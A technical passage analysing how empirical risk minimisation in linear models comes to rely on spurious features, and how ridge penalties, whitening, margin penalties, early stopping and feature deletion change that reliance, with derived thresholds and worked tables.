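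Suppose there are k spurious features with the same scale and correlation but independent noise. Minimum-norm least squares gives them equal weights, since any other split would add both length and noise. Their average contains ρg plus noise of variance (1 − ρ²)/k, so together they act as a single feature whose squared correlation with g is

kρ²/(1 + (k − 1)ρ²).

Ten features with ρ = 0.5 act as a single feature with ρ of about 0.88. The large-B threshold rises from n = 0.25d with one feature to n = 0.77d with ten. At n = d/2, the error on the reversed test is 35% with one feature and 72% with ten. Ten weak cues that all reverse together can therefore reduce accuracy almost as much as one strong cue. The combined feature also has a larger scale, B√(1 + (k − 1)ρ²), which is 1.8B here, so ERM starts to use it at smaller n.

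When the features have different correlations ρ₁, …, ρ_k, large scales and independent noise, their values of ρ²/(1 − ρ²) add up. Two features with correlations of 0.8 and 0.5, for example, act as one with a correlation of 0.82.

Khani and Liang show that the weight on a spurious feature also falls when another spurious feature, positively correlated with it on the training data, takes over part of the fit. Leaving one feature out therefore shifts weight to the others. In the example with ten features, removing one lowers the threshold only from 0.77d to 0.75d, and removing five lowers it to 0.63d. These formulas assume that k is small compared with n, since otherwise the features' sampling errors would matter too.

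### Label noise and labels of plus or minus one

If the labels are g + ε, with independent noise ε of variance σ², the causal weights must also fit ε. This adds σ²γ/(1 − γ) to the objective for every u, so the noise does not change the average reliance or the threshold n = ρ²d. But it adds a random component to the causal weights, which pulls every error rate towards 50%.

The effect is largest near n = d. *Memorizing without overfitting* (2020) explains this peak geometrically. When the numbers of features and examples are equal, the training inputs hardly vary in one direction. Fitting even a little noise along that direction requires a very large weight, which distorts predictions on test inputs that vary normally there. In the paper's linear-regression example, the spread of the training inputs in that direction was 0.006 times that of the test inputs. With more features than examples,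 the corresponding ratio was about 1.9.

Hastie and colleagues derive the size of this effect for independent features of equal variance. The prediction variance due to noise is σ²γ/(1 − γ) below n = d and σ²/(γ − 1) above it, and both expressions diverge at γ = 1. Error therefore falls, rises and falls again as n increases, a pattern called double descent. With σ = 0.5, ρ = 0.9 and large B, ERM's error on the reversed test is 43% at γ = 0.9 instead of 31%. It reaches a low of about 41% near γ = 0.95, rises back to 50% at n = d, and then falls to 32% at γ = 1.1 and 15% at γ = 2. The spurious feature does not cause the errors around n = d, because its weight is close to zero there.

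Binary labels have a similar effect even when they are always correct. The sign of g equals √(2/π)·g plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with g. In high dimensions, fitting this remainder adds as much error as fitting independent noise whose variance relative to the signal is σ² = π/2 − 1, or about 0.57. Least squares trained on labels of +1 and −1 therefore has errors on the reversed test of 82%, 67% and 45% at γ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, instead of 84%, 76% and 31%. The threshold is still ρ²d, but passing it reduces the error much less until n is well above d.

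### Unequal or sparse causal features

So far, all causal features have had the same variance. If their variances differ, the result depends on the variance of the features that carry the signal. Suppose all the features with non-zero true weights have variance λ. By Han and Xu's formula for the average weights, interpolation without a spurious feature would learn a fraction κ = λ/(λ + τ) of the true signal. Repeating the large-B calculation with κ in place of γ shows that ERM beats chance on the reversed test when κ > ρ².

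For instance, suppose 10% of the causal features have variance 10, the rest have variance 1, and n = d/2. The implicit penalty τ is then about 1.19. At ρ = 0.9, ERM beats chance if the signal is in the high-variance features (κ = 0.89) but does worse than chance if it is in the low-variance features (κ = 0.46). If all the variances were equal, κ would be 0.5 wherever the signal was. The ratio n/d can therefore be misleading for image features, where a few directions often account for most of the variation.

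Sparsity does not help minimum-norm least squares. When the causal features have equal variances, the calculated error depends on w∗ only through its length, so a signal in ten features is as hard to learn as one spread over all d. By a standard result from compressed sensing, a method that minimises the sum of absolute weights, such as the lasso with a vanishing penalty, can recover q non-zero weights exactly from noiseless Gaussian data when n is a constant multiple of q log(d/q). In this model, the constant grows as ρ approaches 1, because the spurious feature becomes harder to distinguish from the causal signal. For q = 10 and d = 4,000, q log(d/q) is about 60, whereas the least-squares threshold is 3,240. This advantage disappears when the signal is spread over most of the causal features.

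### How published thresholds compare

A theorem by Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, gives finite-sample conditions for a max-margin classifier to depend more on a spurious feature than on a perfect causal one. Their inputs contain the label y itself, a spurious coordinate equal to plus or minus B, and many coordinates of pure noise. Let p be the total number of coordinates and n₋ the number of minority examples. The result holds with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) when n is large enough, n₋ is below n/10, and

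p ≥ C₁n₋ log(3n) and B > C₂√(p/n₋),

for some constants C₁ and C₂. The second condition says that B²n₋/p must be large, much as B²n/d must not be small for minimum-norm least squares to use a spurious feature.

The first condition limits the number of minority examples rather than the total, so n can exceed the number of coordinates if minority examples are rare enough. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model with logistic loss on 1,000 examples with 300 coordinates, B = 10 and a spurious feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time. The model classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy on the reversed test was below 40%. Least squares would recover the causal rule exactly on the same data, because there are more examples than weights and the causal coordinate equals the label. The threshold n = ρ²d thus applies to the squared loss and not to ERM in general. The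 theorem gives only a sufficient condition for the failure, with unspecified constants, so it cannot be used to calculate how much data would end the failure.

Vankadara and colleagues calculate exact large-d errors for a different problem, where hidden variables affect both the inputs and the label. They measure how well minimum-norm regression predicts the label after an intervention sets the inputs directly. The error depends on d/n and has a double-descent peak, but the decisive threshold is in the strength of the confounding. When, by their measure, the hidden variables account for at least half of the signal that regression picks up, minimum-norm regression does worse than always predicting zero, at every sample size. As in model B, more data cannot remove the error.

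Experiments with neural networks support the direction of the effect in model A, but not its exact threshold. Khani and Liang joined pairs of handwritten digits and trained a small network to classify the left one, with the right digit's label as an extra input that matched the correct answer 90% of the time. After training on 1,000 examples, the network was 96.6% accurate when the two labels matched and 53.4% accurate when they did not. The accuracy gap between this network and one without the extra input shrank as they added training data. The images determine the answer in this experiment, as the causal features do in model A, but a network that learns its own features has no obvious equivalent of d.

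## Regularisation, feature scale and training time

Penalty strength, input scale and training time all affect how much ERM relies on spurious features, and adjusting them requires no information about groups or environments. In model A, least squares without a penalty puts no weight on the spurious feature on average once n exceeds the number of weights. Adding a ridge penalty restores the reliance, and the penalty that predicts ordinary test data best can make the classifier worse than guessing on the reversed test. Whitening, a rescaling of the inputs, can prevent this if the covariance of the inputs is known accurately.

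### How a ridge penalty creates reliance

Ridge regression adds λ times the squared length of the weights to the average squared error. Bombari and Mondelli calculate its spurious covariance C, their measure of reliance on the spurious part. Their Theorem 1 covers Gaussian inputs with n proportional to d and any λ > 0. It states that C is close to

θ∗ᵀΣ (Σ + τI)⁻¹ P Σθ∗.

Here θ∗ = (w∗, 0) holds the true weights, Σ is the covariance matrix of all the inputs, and P sets the causal coordinates to zero. The eigenvalues of Σ must lie between two positive constants. The bound on deviations has the same form as Han and Xu's, so the size of deviation it can rule out shrinks slowly, roughly as d^(−1/4).

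The vector Σθ∗ contains each input's covariance with the label, and (Σ + τI)⁻¹Σθ∗ is the average ridge solution. The formula therefore multiplies each spurious feature's average weight by its covariance with the label and sums the products.

The effective penalty τ is the positive solution of

1 − λ/τ = (1/n) tr((Σ + τI)⁻¹Σ).

A direction in which the inputs have variance e contributes e/(e + τ) to the trace. This is close to 1 if e is much larger than τ and close to 0 if e is much smaller, so the trace is in effect the number of directions that the fit can use freely. Rearranging the equation gives τ = λ/(1 − trace/n). The effective penalty τ is therefore larger than λ, and the gap grows as the number of usable directions approaches n. At λ = 0 with fewer examples than weights, the equation reduces to the one for the implicit penalty of minimum-norm least squares.

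Take one causal and one spurious feature, both with variance 1 and with correlation ρ. Inverting the 2 × 2 matrix gives

C = τρ² / ((1 + τ)² − ρ²).

The spurious weight is zero at τ = 0, peaks at τ = √(1 − ρ²) and falls back towards zero as τ grows. Without a penalty, all the weight is on the causal feature. A small penalty shifts some of it to the correlated spurious feature, because two weights of one half have half the squared length of a single weight of 1. A very large penalty shrinks every weight, including the spurious one.

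Theorem 1 requires many dimensions, but d independent copies of this pair satisfy its assumptions and give the same C for any direction of w∗. Only τ depends on the sample size.

Proposition 5.1 gives three upper bounds on the size of C predicted by Theorem 1. Let Σ_xx and Σ_ss be the covariance matrices of the causal and spurious parts, Σ_sx the covariance between them, and S the covariance of the spurious part once the causal part is known. The bounds are

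- ‖Σ_sx‖, the largest singular value of Σ_sx;
- e_max(Σ)²/τ;
- τ√Var(g) · (e_max(Σ_ss) − e_min(S)) / (e_min(S)√e_min(Σ_xx)),

where e_max and e_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues and g is the true score. The first bound is zero when the two parts are uncorrelated, since there is then no spurious correlation to learn. The second forces C towards zero under a heavy penalty, and the third does so under a light one.

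In the example with pairs, S is (1 − ρ²) times the identity matrix, and the third bound equals τρ²/(1 − ρ²). C behaves exactly this way for small τ. The second bound is looser. At ρ = 0.9 it is 3.6/τ, while C is close to 0.8/τ for large τ.

The third bound also rises with e_max(Σ_ss), which Bombari and Mondelli use to measure how simple the spurious part is. An image background has a few dominant directions because its pixels vary together. In an experiment with 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of boats and trucks, they evened out the variances along the background's directions to different degrees, and reliance on the background fell as the largest variance fell.

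### The penalty that predicts best

A penalty can improve predictions by damping the weights' response to label noise. Near λ = 0, this benefit grows in proportion to λ, while the cost of shrinking the true signal grows only with λ². Bombari and Mondelli's Proposition 5.2 gives the ordinary test loss, meaning the squared error on the training distribution, as approximately

(σ² + τ²‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹Σ^(1/2)θ∗‖²) / (1 − (1/n) tr((Σ + τI)⁻²Σ²)),

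where σ² is the variance of the label noise. The second term in the numerator is the cost of shrinking the signal, and the denominator accounts for the noise that the weights absorb.

Proposition 5.3 compares this loss with C when n exceeds 2d, the number of weights. The loss first falls as λ increases, and beyond some value λ_L it only rises. If the causal features are uncorrelated with variance 1, C is never negative and rises until at least some value λ_C. When 2d/n is small enough, λ_L is at most λ_C, so the ordinary loss is lowest at a penalty where reliance is still rising.

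The condition on 2d/n is sufficient but far from necessary. With ρ = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the example with pairs meets it only when n is more than 2,000 times d, but at n = 5d the formulas already give the lowest ordinary loss at λ = 0.10 and the peak of C at λ = 0.35. Bombari and Mondelli's experiments showed the same pattern. Around λ = 0.1, the ordinary loss fell and C rose as λ increased, and C peaked near λ = 1 on Gaussian data and near λ = 10 on coloured digits.

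More reliance in this sense does not always raise the loss on a shifted test. The table gives the losses for the pairs at n = 5d. The last two columns use Han and Xu's description of the ridge weights as an average plus Gaussian noise. A model that always predicts zero has a loss of 1.25.

| Penalty λ | Spurious covariance C | Loss, training distribution | Loss, no correlation | Loss, reversed test |
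|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 1.13 | 1.84 |
| 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| 2.00 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.14 |

Without a penalty, C is zero on average, but the loss on the reversed test is the highest in the table. Label noise produces random weights on all d spurious features, which C does not capture because it averages over the noise. These weights nearly cancel against the causal ones on the training distribution, but stop cancelling when the correlation changes. In this example, λ = 0.10 minimises the loss on all three test distributions.

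With only a few spurious features, those random weights are negligible compared with the systematic reliance. In model A with one spurious feature of scale B = 3, ρ = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and n = 2d, the penalty with the lowest ordinary loss is about 0.91, just below the value of 1.02 at which reliance peaks. This penalty lowers the ordinary loss from 0.50 to 0.43 but raises the loss on the reversed test from 0.50 to 2.29. The share of predictions with the wrong sign falls from 14.8% to 13.6% on the ordinary test and rises from 14.8% to 76% on the reversed test. Tuning the penalty by cross-validation would therefore reduce the ordinary error by about one percentage point but produce a classifier that does much worse than guessing after a reversal.

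### Wide models act as if they had a penalty

Some models behave as if they had a ridge penalty even when λ is zero. Bombari and Mondelli show this for the random features model, a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random starting values. The first layer computes φ(Vz), where z is the input, V is a Gaussian matrix with p rows and φ is a nonlinear function. The second layer is a linear model fitted to the p outputs.

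Their Theorem 2 assumes that n is proportional to d, that p grows faster than n log⁴ n, and that φ is odd and has a linear component. The network's prediction on a new input then approaches that of ridge regression on the original 2d inputs, with penalty

λ̃ = (2d/n)(μ̃²/μ₁²) + 2dλ/(μ₁²p).

The number μ₁ measures the linear part of φ, and μ̃² is the total strength of its nonlinear parts. The first term remains when λ = 0.

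The proof starts from the matrix of inner products between the network's features for different training examples. Divided by p, this matrix is close to

μ₁² ZZᵀ/(2d) + μ̃² I,

where the rows of Z are the training inputs. The linear part of φ reproduces the inner products of the original inputs. The nonlinear parts are nearly uncorrelated from one training example to the next, so they add only to the diagonal, exactly as a ridge penalty does. They let the network fit each training label separately without affecting predictions on new inputs, and the remaining linear fit no longer has to interpolate the noise.

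Widening the network does not remove the first term of λ̃, and it weakens any explicit penalty because the second term shrinks as p grows. More data relative to d reduces the first term but leaves the second unchanged.

In the paper's simulation with d = 400, n = 2,000 and no explicit penalty, the tanh function gave an effective penalty of about 0.05, and the model clearly relied on the spurious part. A function with a tenth of the relative nonlinear strength gave a penalty of about 0.005 and almost no reliance. A fully trained two-layer network with almost no penalty also relied significantly on the spurious part on coloured digits and CIFAR-10. This is consistent with the theorem, but the theorem doesn't cover this network because its first layer learns.

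### Hidden confounding can call for a stronger penalty

Vankadara and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that a robust model often needs a stronger penalty than an accurate one. In their model of hidden confounding, setting the inputs directly would change the label through the true causal weights β. Regression on observed data instead converges to β + Γ, where Γ is the contribution of the hidden variables. The strength of the confounding is

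ζ = Γ·(β + Γ) / ‖β + Γ‖².

If β and Γ are perpendicular, ζ is the share of the squared length of β + Γ that comes from the hidden variables.

With unlimited data and uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, ridge regression with penalty λ gives (β + Γ)/(1 + λ). The squared distance from this vector to β is smallest when 1/(1 + λ) = 1 − ζ, so the best penalty is ζ/(1 − ζ) for predicting the effect of an intervention and zero for ordinary prediction.

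For finite samples with uncorrelated inputs, the best penalty for ordinary prediction is d/n times the noise variance divided by ‖β + Γ‖². Vankadara and colleagues prove that the best causal penalty exceeds this value exactly when ζ > 0, increases with ζ, and is infinite when ζ ≥ 1. With n = 2d and a signal four times as strong as the noise, the best penalty is 0.125 for ordinary prediction and about 1.15 for causal prediction at ζ = 0.5. When ζ is negative, confounding hides part of the causal effect, and the best causal penalty is smaller than the best penalty for ordinary prediction. In the same example, the best causal penalty is zero or negative when ζ ≤ −0.5.

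These results do not contradict those of Bombari and Mondelli, because the two models make different assumptions. In their model, the inputs include all the causal features, so unpenalised least squares is centred on the true weights and a penalty moves it away from them. Under confounding, least squares is centred on the wrong weights, and shrinking them can bring them closer to the true ones. At test time, the relation between the causal and spurious inputs changes in their model but the label's dependence on the inputs does not, whereas under confounding the inputs keep their distribution and the label's dependence on them changes.

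The penalty's benefit under confounding is also mainly in squared error. With uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the penalty shrinks the average weights without changing their direction, so a classifier that uses only the sign of the score still has an average direction of β + Γ.

### Feature scale and whitening

A penalty on squared weights favours features with large variance. Holstege and colleagues express this preference in terms of the directions along which the training inputs vary independently. Let e_j be the variance along direction j, and a_j the weight on that direction after rescaling it to variance 1. The max-margin classifier then minimises

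Σ_j a_j²/e_j

among all classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1. A direction with variance 25 costs one twenty-fifth as much as a direction with variance 1 for the same effect on the score. The same weighting appears in logistic regression with a ridge penalty.

Whitening centres the inputs, removes the correlations between them and rescales every direction to variance 1. Standardisation rescales each feature separately but keeps the correlations, so some directions still have large variance.

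In model A, whitening with the true covariance matrix removes the systematic reliance at any penalty and sample size. Whitening makes all the variances equal, so ridge regression shrinks every average weight by the same factor. Converting these average weights back to the original inputs gives a multiple of θ∗, whose spurious entry is zero.

In practice, the covariance matrix must be estimated from data. If it is estimated from the same n training examples and n exceeds the number of weights, ridge regression on the whitened inputs gives the ordinary least squares solution divided by 1 + λ. This solution has no average reliance in model A, but it is as sensitive to label noise as least squares, and this sensitivity is severe when n is only slightly larger than the number of weights.

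When n is smaller than the number of weights, whitening with the training covariance achieves even less in model A. The proof of the theorem by Holstege and colleagues shows why. After centring and whitening, the training inputs all have the same length and nearly the same angles to one another, like the corners of a regular simplex. With equally many positive and negative labels, the max-margin classifier then gives every example a margin of exactly 1. In terms of the original inputs, this classifier is the minimum-norm least-squares fit to the labels, the same solution that relies on a large spurious feature when n < d.

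At n = d/2 with ρ = 0.9 and a large spurious feature, the error on the reversed test is therefore still 67%. Minimum-norm least squares after whitening with the true covariance would have an error of 34%, whatever the test correlation. Whitening does not use the labels, so a large unlabelled sample from the training distribution could provide an accurate covariance matrix.

Their Theorem 1 gives a more favourable result because the causal signal sits in one coordinate. It uses their variant of model B, with B as the scale of the spurious coordinate, σ² as the variance of the causal and spurious coordinates before scaling, q noise coordinates, and a correlation of ρ between the hidden attribute and the label. As q and n grow with q/n approaching ψ > 1, the max-margin classifier on whitened data has causal and spurious weights that converge to

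(h − ρ²)/(h² − ρ²) and ρσ²/(B(h² − ρ²)), with h = 1 + σ².

After whitening, the spurious weight multiplied by B does not depend on the feature's scale. The weights are those that least squares would give the two coordinates with unlimited data. For the paper's simulation, with σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.8, the causal weight is 0.97 and the rescaled spurious weight is 0.02. With σ = 1 they would be 0.40 and 0.24, because the spurious coordinate then adds useful information about the label and whitening does not remove it.

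The weights on the noise coordinates add a random term to the score whose variance is proportional to 1/(ψ − 1). For the simulated values, the limiting error on minority examples is about 0.2% at q = 1.1n and 17% at q = 1.01n. Accuracy also fell sharply around q = n in simulations with n = 1,000. When there are nearly as many examples as dimensions, some directions have almost no variance in the sample, and whitening enlarges them until the classifier can use them to fit the labels. The paper therefore uses a shrinkage estimator, which adjusts the sample variances to correct for this.

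On real data, whitening the outputs of pretrained networks before fitting a logistic regression with equal weight on each class improved worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, the gain was 13.5 percentage points over the raw features and 23.6 points over standardised ones. Whitening also helped on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious attribute is gender.

On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words correlate with contradiction, the difference was not statistically significant. Whitening still shifted the classifier towards lower-variance directions, but the negation words may not lie in the high-variance ones. Whitening reduces the use of large-scale features whether they are spurious or causal, so it could hurt if the causal signal had the larger scale.

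### Controlling the margin does not remove the preference

Puli and colleagues attribute reliance on spurious features to the max-margin tendency of logistic loss, and propose penalties that discourage large margins. One adds (α/2)f² to the loss on each example, where f is the model's score. Holstege and colleagues show that, for centred inputs, adding this penalty is the same as whitening the inputs and then applying a ridge penalty.

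It does not always help, even with unlimited data. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) study a linear network trained on a mixture of Gaussian clusters, in which a few large clusters share the spurious attribute. They use the neural tangent kernel, a function of two inputs that describes how a training step on one changes the output on the other. For a linear network, the kernel is proportional to the inner product of the inputs. Its eigenfunctions are the directions that gradient descent learns independently, each at a speed set by its eigenvalue.

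An eigenvalue here is the average variance within the clusters plus a term that grows with the size of the clusters lying in that direction and with their distance from the origin. Directions associated with large clusters are therefore learned first. They also keep more influence after training. If the cluster centres μ_j are perpendicular and cluster j makes up a fraction π_j of the data, squared loss gives its direction a weight of size

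π_j‖μ_j‖ / (s + π_j‖μ_j‖²),

where s is the average variance within clusters. For centres at distance 1, clusters with 45% and 5% of the data have weights of 0.47 and 0.09 when s = 0.5. When s = 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. The imbalance after training thus depends on the spread within clusters, which earlier analyses often assumed to be small.

As α grows, the ratio between any two weights under logistic loss approaches their ratio under squared loss. A large α keeps the scores f near zero, where log(1 + e^(−yf)) is close to log 2 − yf/2. Adding (α/2)f² and completing the square gives (α/2)(f − y/(2α))² plus a constant, which is squared loss with each label y divided by 2α. Therefore, if squared loss favours the large clusters, so does logistic loss with a large α.

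Puli and colleagues' argument for margin control assumes a causal coordinate that exactly equals the label, so equal margins force the spurious weight to zero. With variation inside the clusters, no linear classifier gives equal margins, and the least-squares solution gives more weight to the clusters with more data.

Lim and colleagues found the same dependence on variance when they trained a two-layer nonlinear network on four clusters in the plane. On Waterbirds and CelebA, they also found that labels based on the spurious attribute matched the leading eigenfunctions of a pretrained network more closely than the true labels did. This comparison is weaker evidence than the calculation because they chose the spurious labels by inspecting the network's test predictions.

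### Stopping before convergence

With squared loss, gradient descent shrinks the error along each direction at a rate proportional to the inputs' variance in that direction. In model A with unlimited data, ρ = 0.9 and B = 10, the two directions that involve the spurious feature have variances of about 101 and 0.19. If time is scaled so that the error along a direction of variance 1 shrinks like e^(−t), reliance on the spurious feature rises to almost 0.9 by about t = 0.05, then decays like e^(−0.19t) and drops below 0.1 only after t = 12. Stopping early therefore leaves some reliance, much as a ridge penalty does, but the remaining reliance falls exponentially with training time.

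With logistic loss on separable data, the weight on the spurious feature falls slowly during training. Nagarajan and colleagues call the result statistical skew. They distinguish it from geometric skew, in which separating the whole sample with causal features alone takes much larger weights than separating only the minority examples.

Statistical skew appears even in the four-point example, where the causal feature equals the label y and the max-margin classifier ignores the spurious one. Let the spurious feature equal y on a fraction p of the examples and −y on the rest. Replace the logistic loss by e^(−yf), which behaves similarly late in training, and let w and v be the causal and spurious weights. In continuous time starting from zero, the equations for w + v and w − v separate and give

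w + v = ln(1 + 2pt) and w − v = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

The spurious weight v therefore rises towards ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) and never returns to zero. The ratio v/w shrinks only because w keeps growing like ln t. For p = 0.95, it is 0.62 at t = 10, 0.24 at t = 1,000 and still 0.11 at t = 1,000,000.

All examples have the same loss at the start, so the first steps increase v in proportion to the average correlation, 2p − 1. Later steps put more emphasis on the minority examples, whose loss is higher, but by then all the gradients are small.

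Nagarajan and colleagues prove a similar rate when there are many causal features, as long as these determine the label, are independent of the spurious feature given the label, and the data have no geometric skew. If B is the size of the spurious feature, the ratio of the spurious to the causal part of the score lies between constant multiples of

ln[(1 + p)/(1 + √(p(1 − p)))] / ln t and ln[p/(1 − p)] / ln t.

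The spurious part of the score is vB, and the causal part is |w·x|. Both bounds are zero at p = 0.5 and increase with the correlation.

In the four-point example, this leftover weight causes no errors as long as the spurious feature keeps its training values, because v stays below w. At t = 1,000, the classifier would make a mistake only if the feature disagreed with the label and were at least about four times as large at test as in training. A smaller change is enough for examples with a weaker causal signal.

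To isolate the effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every training image, one with a spurious feature that agreed with the label and one with a spurious feature that disagreed. They then repeated the agreeing copies to outnumber the others ten to one. Repeating an example does not change which classifiers separate the data or their margins, so the max-margin solution stays the same. Nevertheless, networks trained on the unbalanced versions of the digits and CIFAR-10 were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature's scale and correlation.

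*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* reports that larger training steps made deep networks more robust on a range of synthetic and image datasets. The linear theory does not predict this, because the limiting direction that Soudry and colleagues derive is the same for every sufficiently small step size.

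## Removing the spurious directions: when it beats ERM

The most direct way to debias a linear classifier is to delete the spurious features before training. Deletion loses whatever those features would still contribute at test time, so whether it beats ERM depends on how much their correlation with the label weakens. In model A with ρ = 0.9, a large spurious feature and n = d/2, deletion gives a lower squared error than ERM whenever the test correlation is below 0.72. Once n exceeds about 0.7d, deletion gives a lower error even on the training distribution. These thresholds come from direct calculation rather than a published theorem, and they assume that the spurious features are known exactly. If the spurious direction has to be estimated, that can take more annotated examples than the training set contains.

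### Deleting a known spurious feature in model A

Without the spurious feature, minimum-norm least squares projects w∗ onto the span of the n training inputs, so w·w∗ and ‖w‖² both equal γ. The squared error in predicting the true score g is ‖w∗ − w‖² = 1 − γ, and the predicted score has the wrong sign on a fraction arccos(√γ)/π of examples. Neither error depends on the test correlation ρ′.

ERM's squared error does depend on it. For large B, w·w∗ and ‖w‖² are equal, and 1 − w·w∗ = u/ρ. Expanding the squared difference between the score and g gives

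u/ρ + u²(1 − 2ρ′/ρ), with u = ρ(1 − γ)/(1 − ρ²γ).

At ρ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, this is 0.27 on the training distribution, 1.41 when the correlation vanishes and 2.56 when it reverses, compared with 0.50 after deletion. Requiring ERM's error to exceed 1 − γ and simplifying shows that deletion has the lower squared error exactly when

ρ′ < ρ(1 − ρ²γ²) / (2(1 − γ)).

With very few examples, the threshold is ρ/2. It rises with γ and passes ρ at γ = (1 − √(1 − ρ²))/ρ², which is 0.70 for ρ = 0.9. Beyond that point, the spurious feature increases test error even if the training and test distributions are the same, because the causal weights that cancel its noise on the training examples add more error on new examples than the feature removes.

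The condition for deletion to make fewer sign errors than ERM is similar, but stricter when data are scarce. A debiased score has correlation √γ with the true score, while an ERM score based almost entirely on s has correlation ρ′. For small γ, deletion therefore makes fewer errors only if ρ′ is below roughly √γ. The table uses ρ = 0.9 and large B.

| γ = n/d | Wrong signs after deletion | Deletion has lower squared error if ρ′ is below | Deletion has fewer wrong signs if ρ′ is below |
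|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 18% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 10% | any value | any value |

The feature's scale also matters. When γB² is much smaller than 1, ERM barely uses the spurious feature, and this slight use reduces the squared error as long as the test correlation is clearly positive. Deleting such a feature helps only when that correlation is close to zero or negative.

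Independent label noise adds the same amount, σ²γ/(1 − γ), to both squared errors, so it leaves the condition unchanged, but it limits what deletion can achieve. With labels of +1 and −1, the debiased classifier misclassifies 42%, 34% and 38% of examples at γ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, while ERM misclassifies 82%, 67% and 45% of the reversed test. The increase from 34% to 38% comes from the double-descent peak near n = d, which deletion does not remove.

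Once n exceeds d, unpenalised least squares no longer relies systematically on s, and deleting s changes little. With a ridge penalty, deleting s helps again. In the earlier example with B = 3 and n = 2d, ERM with the penalty tuned for the ordinary test has an error of 13.6% on that test and 76% on the reversed one. Deleting s and retuning the penalty gives an error of 13.8% on both, which is 0.2 percentage points worse on the ordinary test and more than 60 points better on the reversed one.

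If there are several spurious features, all of them have to be deleted. In the earlier example with ten spurious features and n = d/2, deleting nine reduces ERM's error on the reversed test from 72% to 35%, and deleting the tenth as well reduces it to 25%.

For images, the closest equivalent to deletion is removing the background. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ERM trained and tested on Waterbirds with only the bird visible had a worst-group accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 64.9% on the full images. On a version in which no training bird appeared on the "wrong" background, removing the background raised worst-group accuracy from 46.4% to 83.0%.

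Several debiasing methods scored above 85.6% on the standard version while using the full images, which Liu and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting to the benchmark. Class imbalance may also explain these scores. Waterbirds make up less than a quarter of the training set, and upweighting the small groups corrects for that imbalance, whereas removing the background does not.

### Model B: the causal signal must be learnable

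In model B, a simple stand-in for ERM is the averaging classifier, whose weight vector is the average of y times the input over the training set. Ridge regression approaches the same direction as its penalty grows. Let S = ‖μ_c‖² and T = ‖μ_s‖² be the squared causal and spurious signals, and let the noise have unit variance. Each weight then has sampling variance 1/n, which adds about d/n to the squared length of the weight vector. With the spurious coordinate deleted, the error is

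Q( S / √(S + d/n) ).

When d/n is much larger than S, the argument is about √(nS²/d). So even if the debiased classifier ignores the spurious feature completely, it does little better than guessing unless n is large compared with d/S².

With the spurious coordinate kept, training correlation θ and test correlation θ′, the error is

Q( (S + θθ′T) / √(S + θ²T + d/n) ).

For θ > 0, comparing the two shows that deletion wins exactly when

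θ′ < (S/(θT)) · (√(1 + θ²T/(S + d/n)) − 1).

For S = T = 4 and θ = 0.9, this gives the following results.

| Sample size | Error after deletion | ERM, no correlation | ERM, reversed test | Deletion wins if θ′ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = d/100 | 35% | 35% | 47% | 0.02 |
| n = d/4 | 8% | 12% | 41% | 0.21 |
| Unlimited | 2% | 7% | 39% | 0.38 |

As in model A, more data widens the range of test correlations for which deletion beats ERM. But in model B, deletion is still needed even with unlimited data, because ERM continues to use the spurious coordinate.

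### When the spurious direction has to be estimated

An analyst often has to estimate the spurious direction in the input space before removing it, because a feature such as a background or a writing style may not have its own column in the data. If the estimate is off by an angle φ, projecting it out leaves one coordinate that mixes a causal feature with a copy of s whose scale has shrunk from B to B′ = B sin φ.

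ERM still exploits this remainder if it is large enough. Repeating the cost calculation for minimum-norm least squares in model A, with a small φ, gives a reliance of

u = ρ(1 − γ) / (1 − ρ²γ + (d/n)/B′²).

The last term in the denominator suppresses the reliance only if B′² is small compared with d/n. A feature with a large B can leave a sizeable remainder even at an angle of one or two degrees, so a small angle is not enough.

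The number of annotations this takes depends on how the analyst estimates the direction. Suppose the analyst records s/B for N separate examples, chosen so that s is uncorrelated with the label, and averages the product of s/B and the input vector. The average has length about B along the spurious direction, plus noise of variance 1/N in each of the d causal coordinates. Therefore tan²φ = d/(NB²), and B′² is about d/N when B is large. B cancels because a stronger feature is easier to locate, but a given angular error leaves more of it in the data.

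With B′² = d/N, the last term in the denominator becomes N/n, so N has to be several times the size of the training set. The table gives the error on the reversed test at γ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9.

| Annotated examples N | Reliance u | Error on the reversed test |
|---|---|---|
| None (no removal) | 0.76 | 76% |
| 0.1n | 0.65 | 71% |
| n | 0.28 | 43% |
| 3n | 0.13 | 31% |
| 10n | 0.04 | 27% |
| Direction known exactly | 0 | 25% |

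Prior knowledge can greatly reduce this number. If the analyst knows that the spurious feature is one of the recorded inputs, they only have to identify which one. The largest of d noisy averages is about √(2 log d/N), so with d = 4,000 and B = 1, a few dozen annotated examples would usually be enough.

The averaging classifier in model B also needs fewer annotated examples. For this classifier, the remainder matters only relative to the causal signal S, so it is enough for N to be much larger than d/S. In the example above with n = d/4, annotating N = d examples reduces the error on the reversed test from 41% to 13%, compared with 8% for exact deletion.

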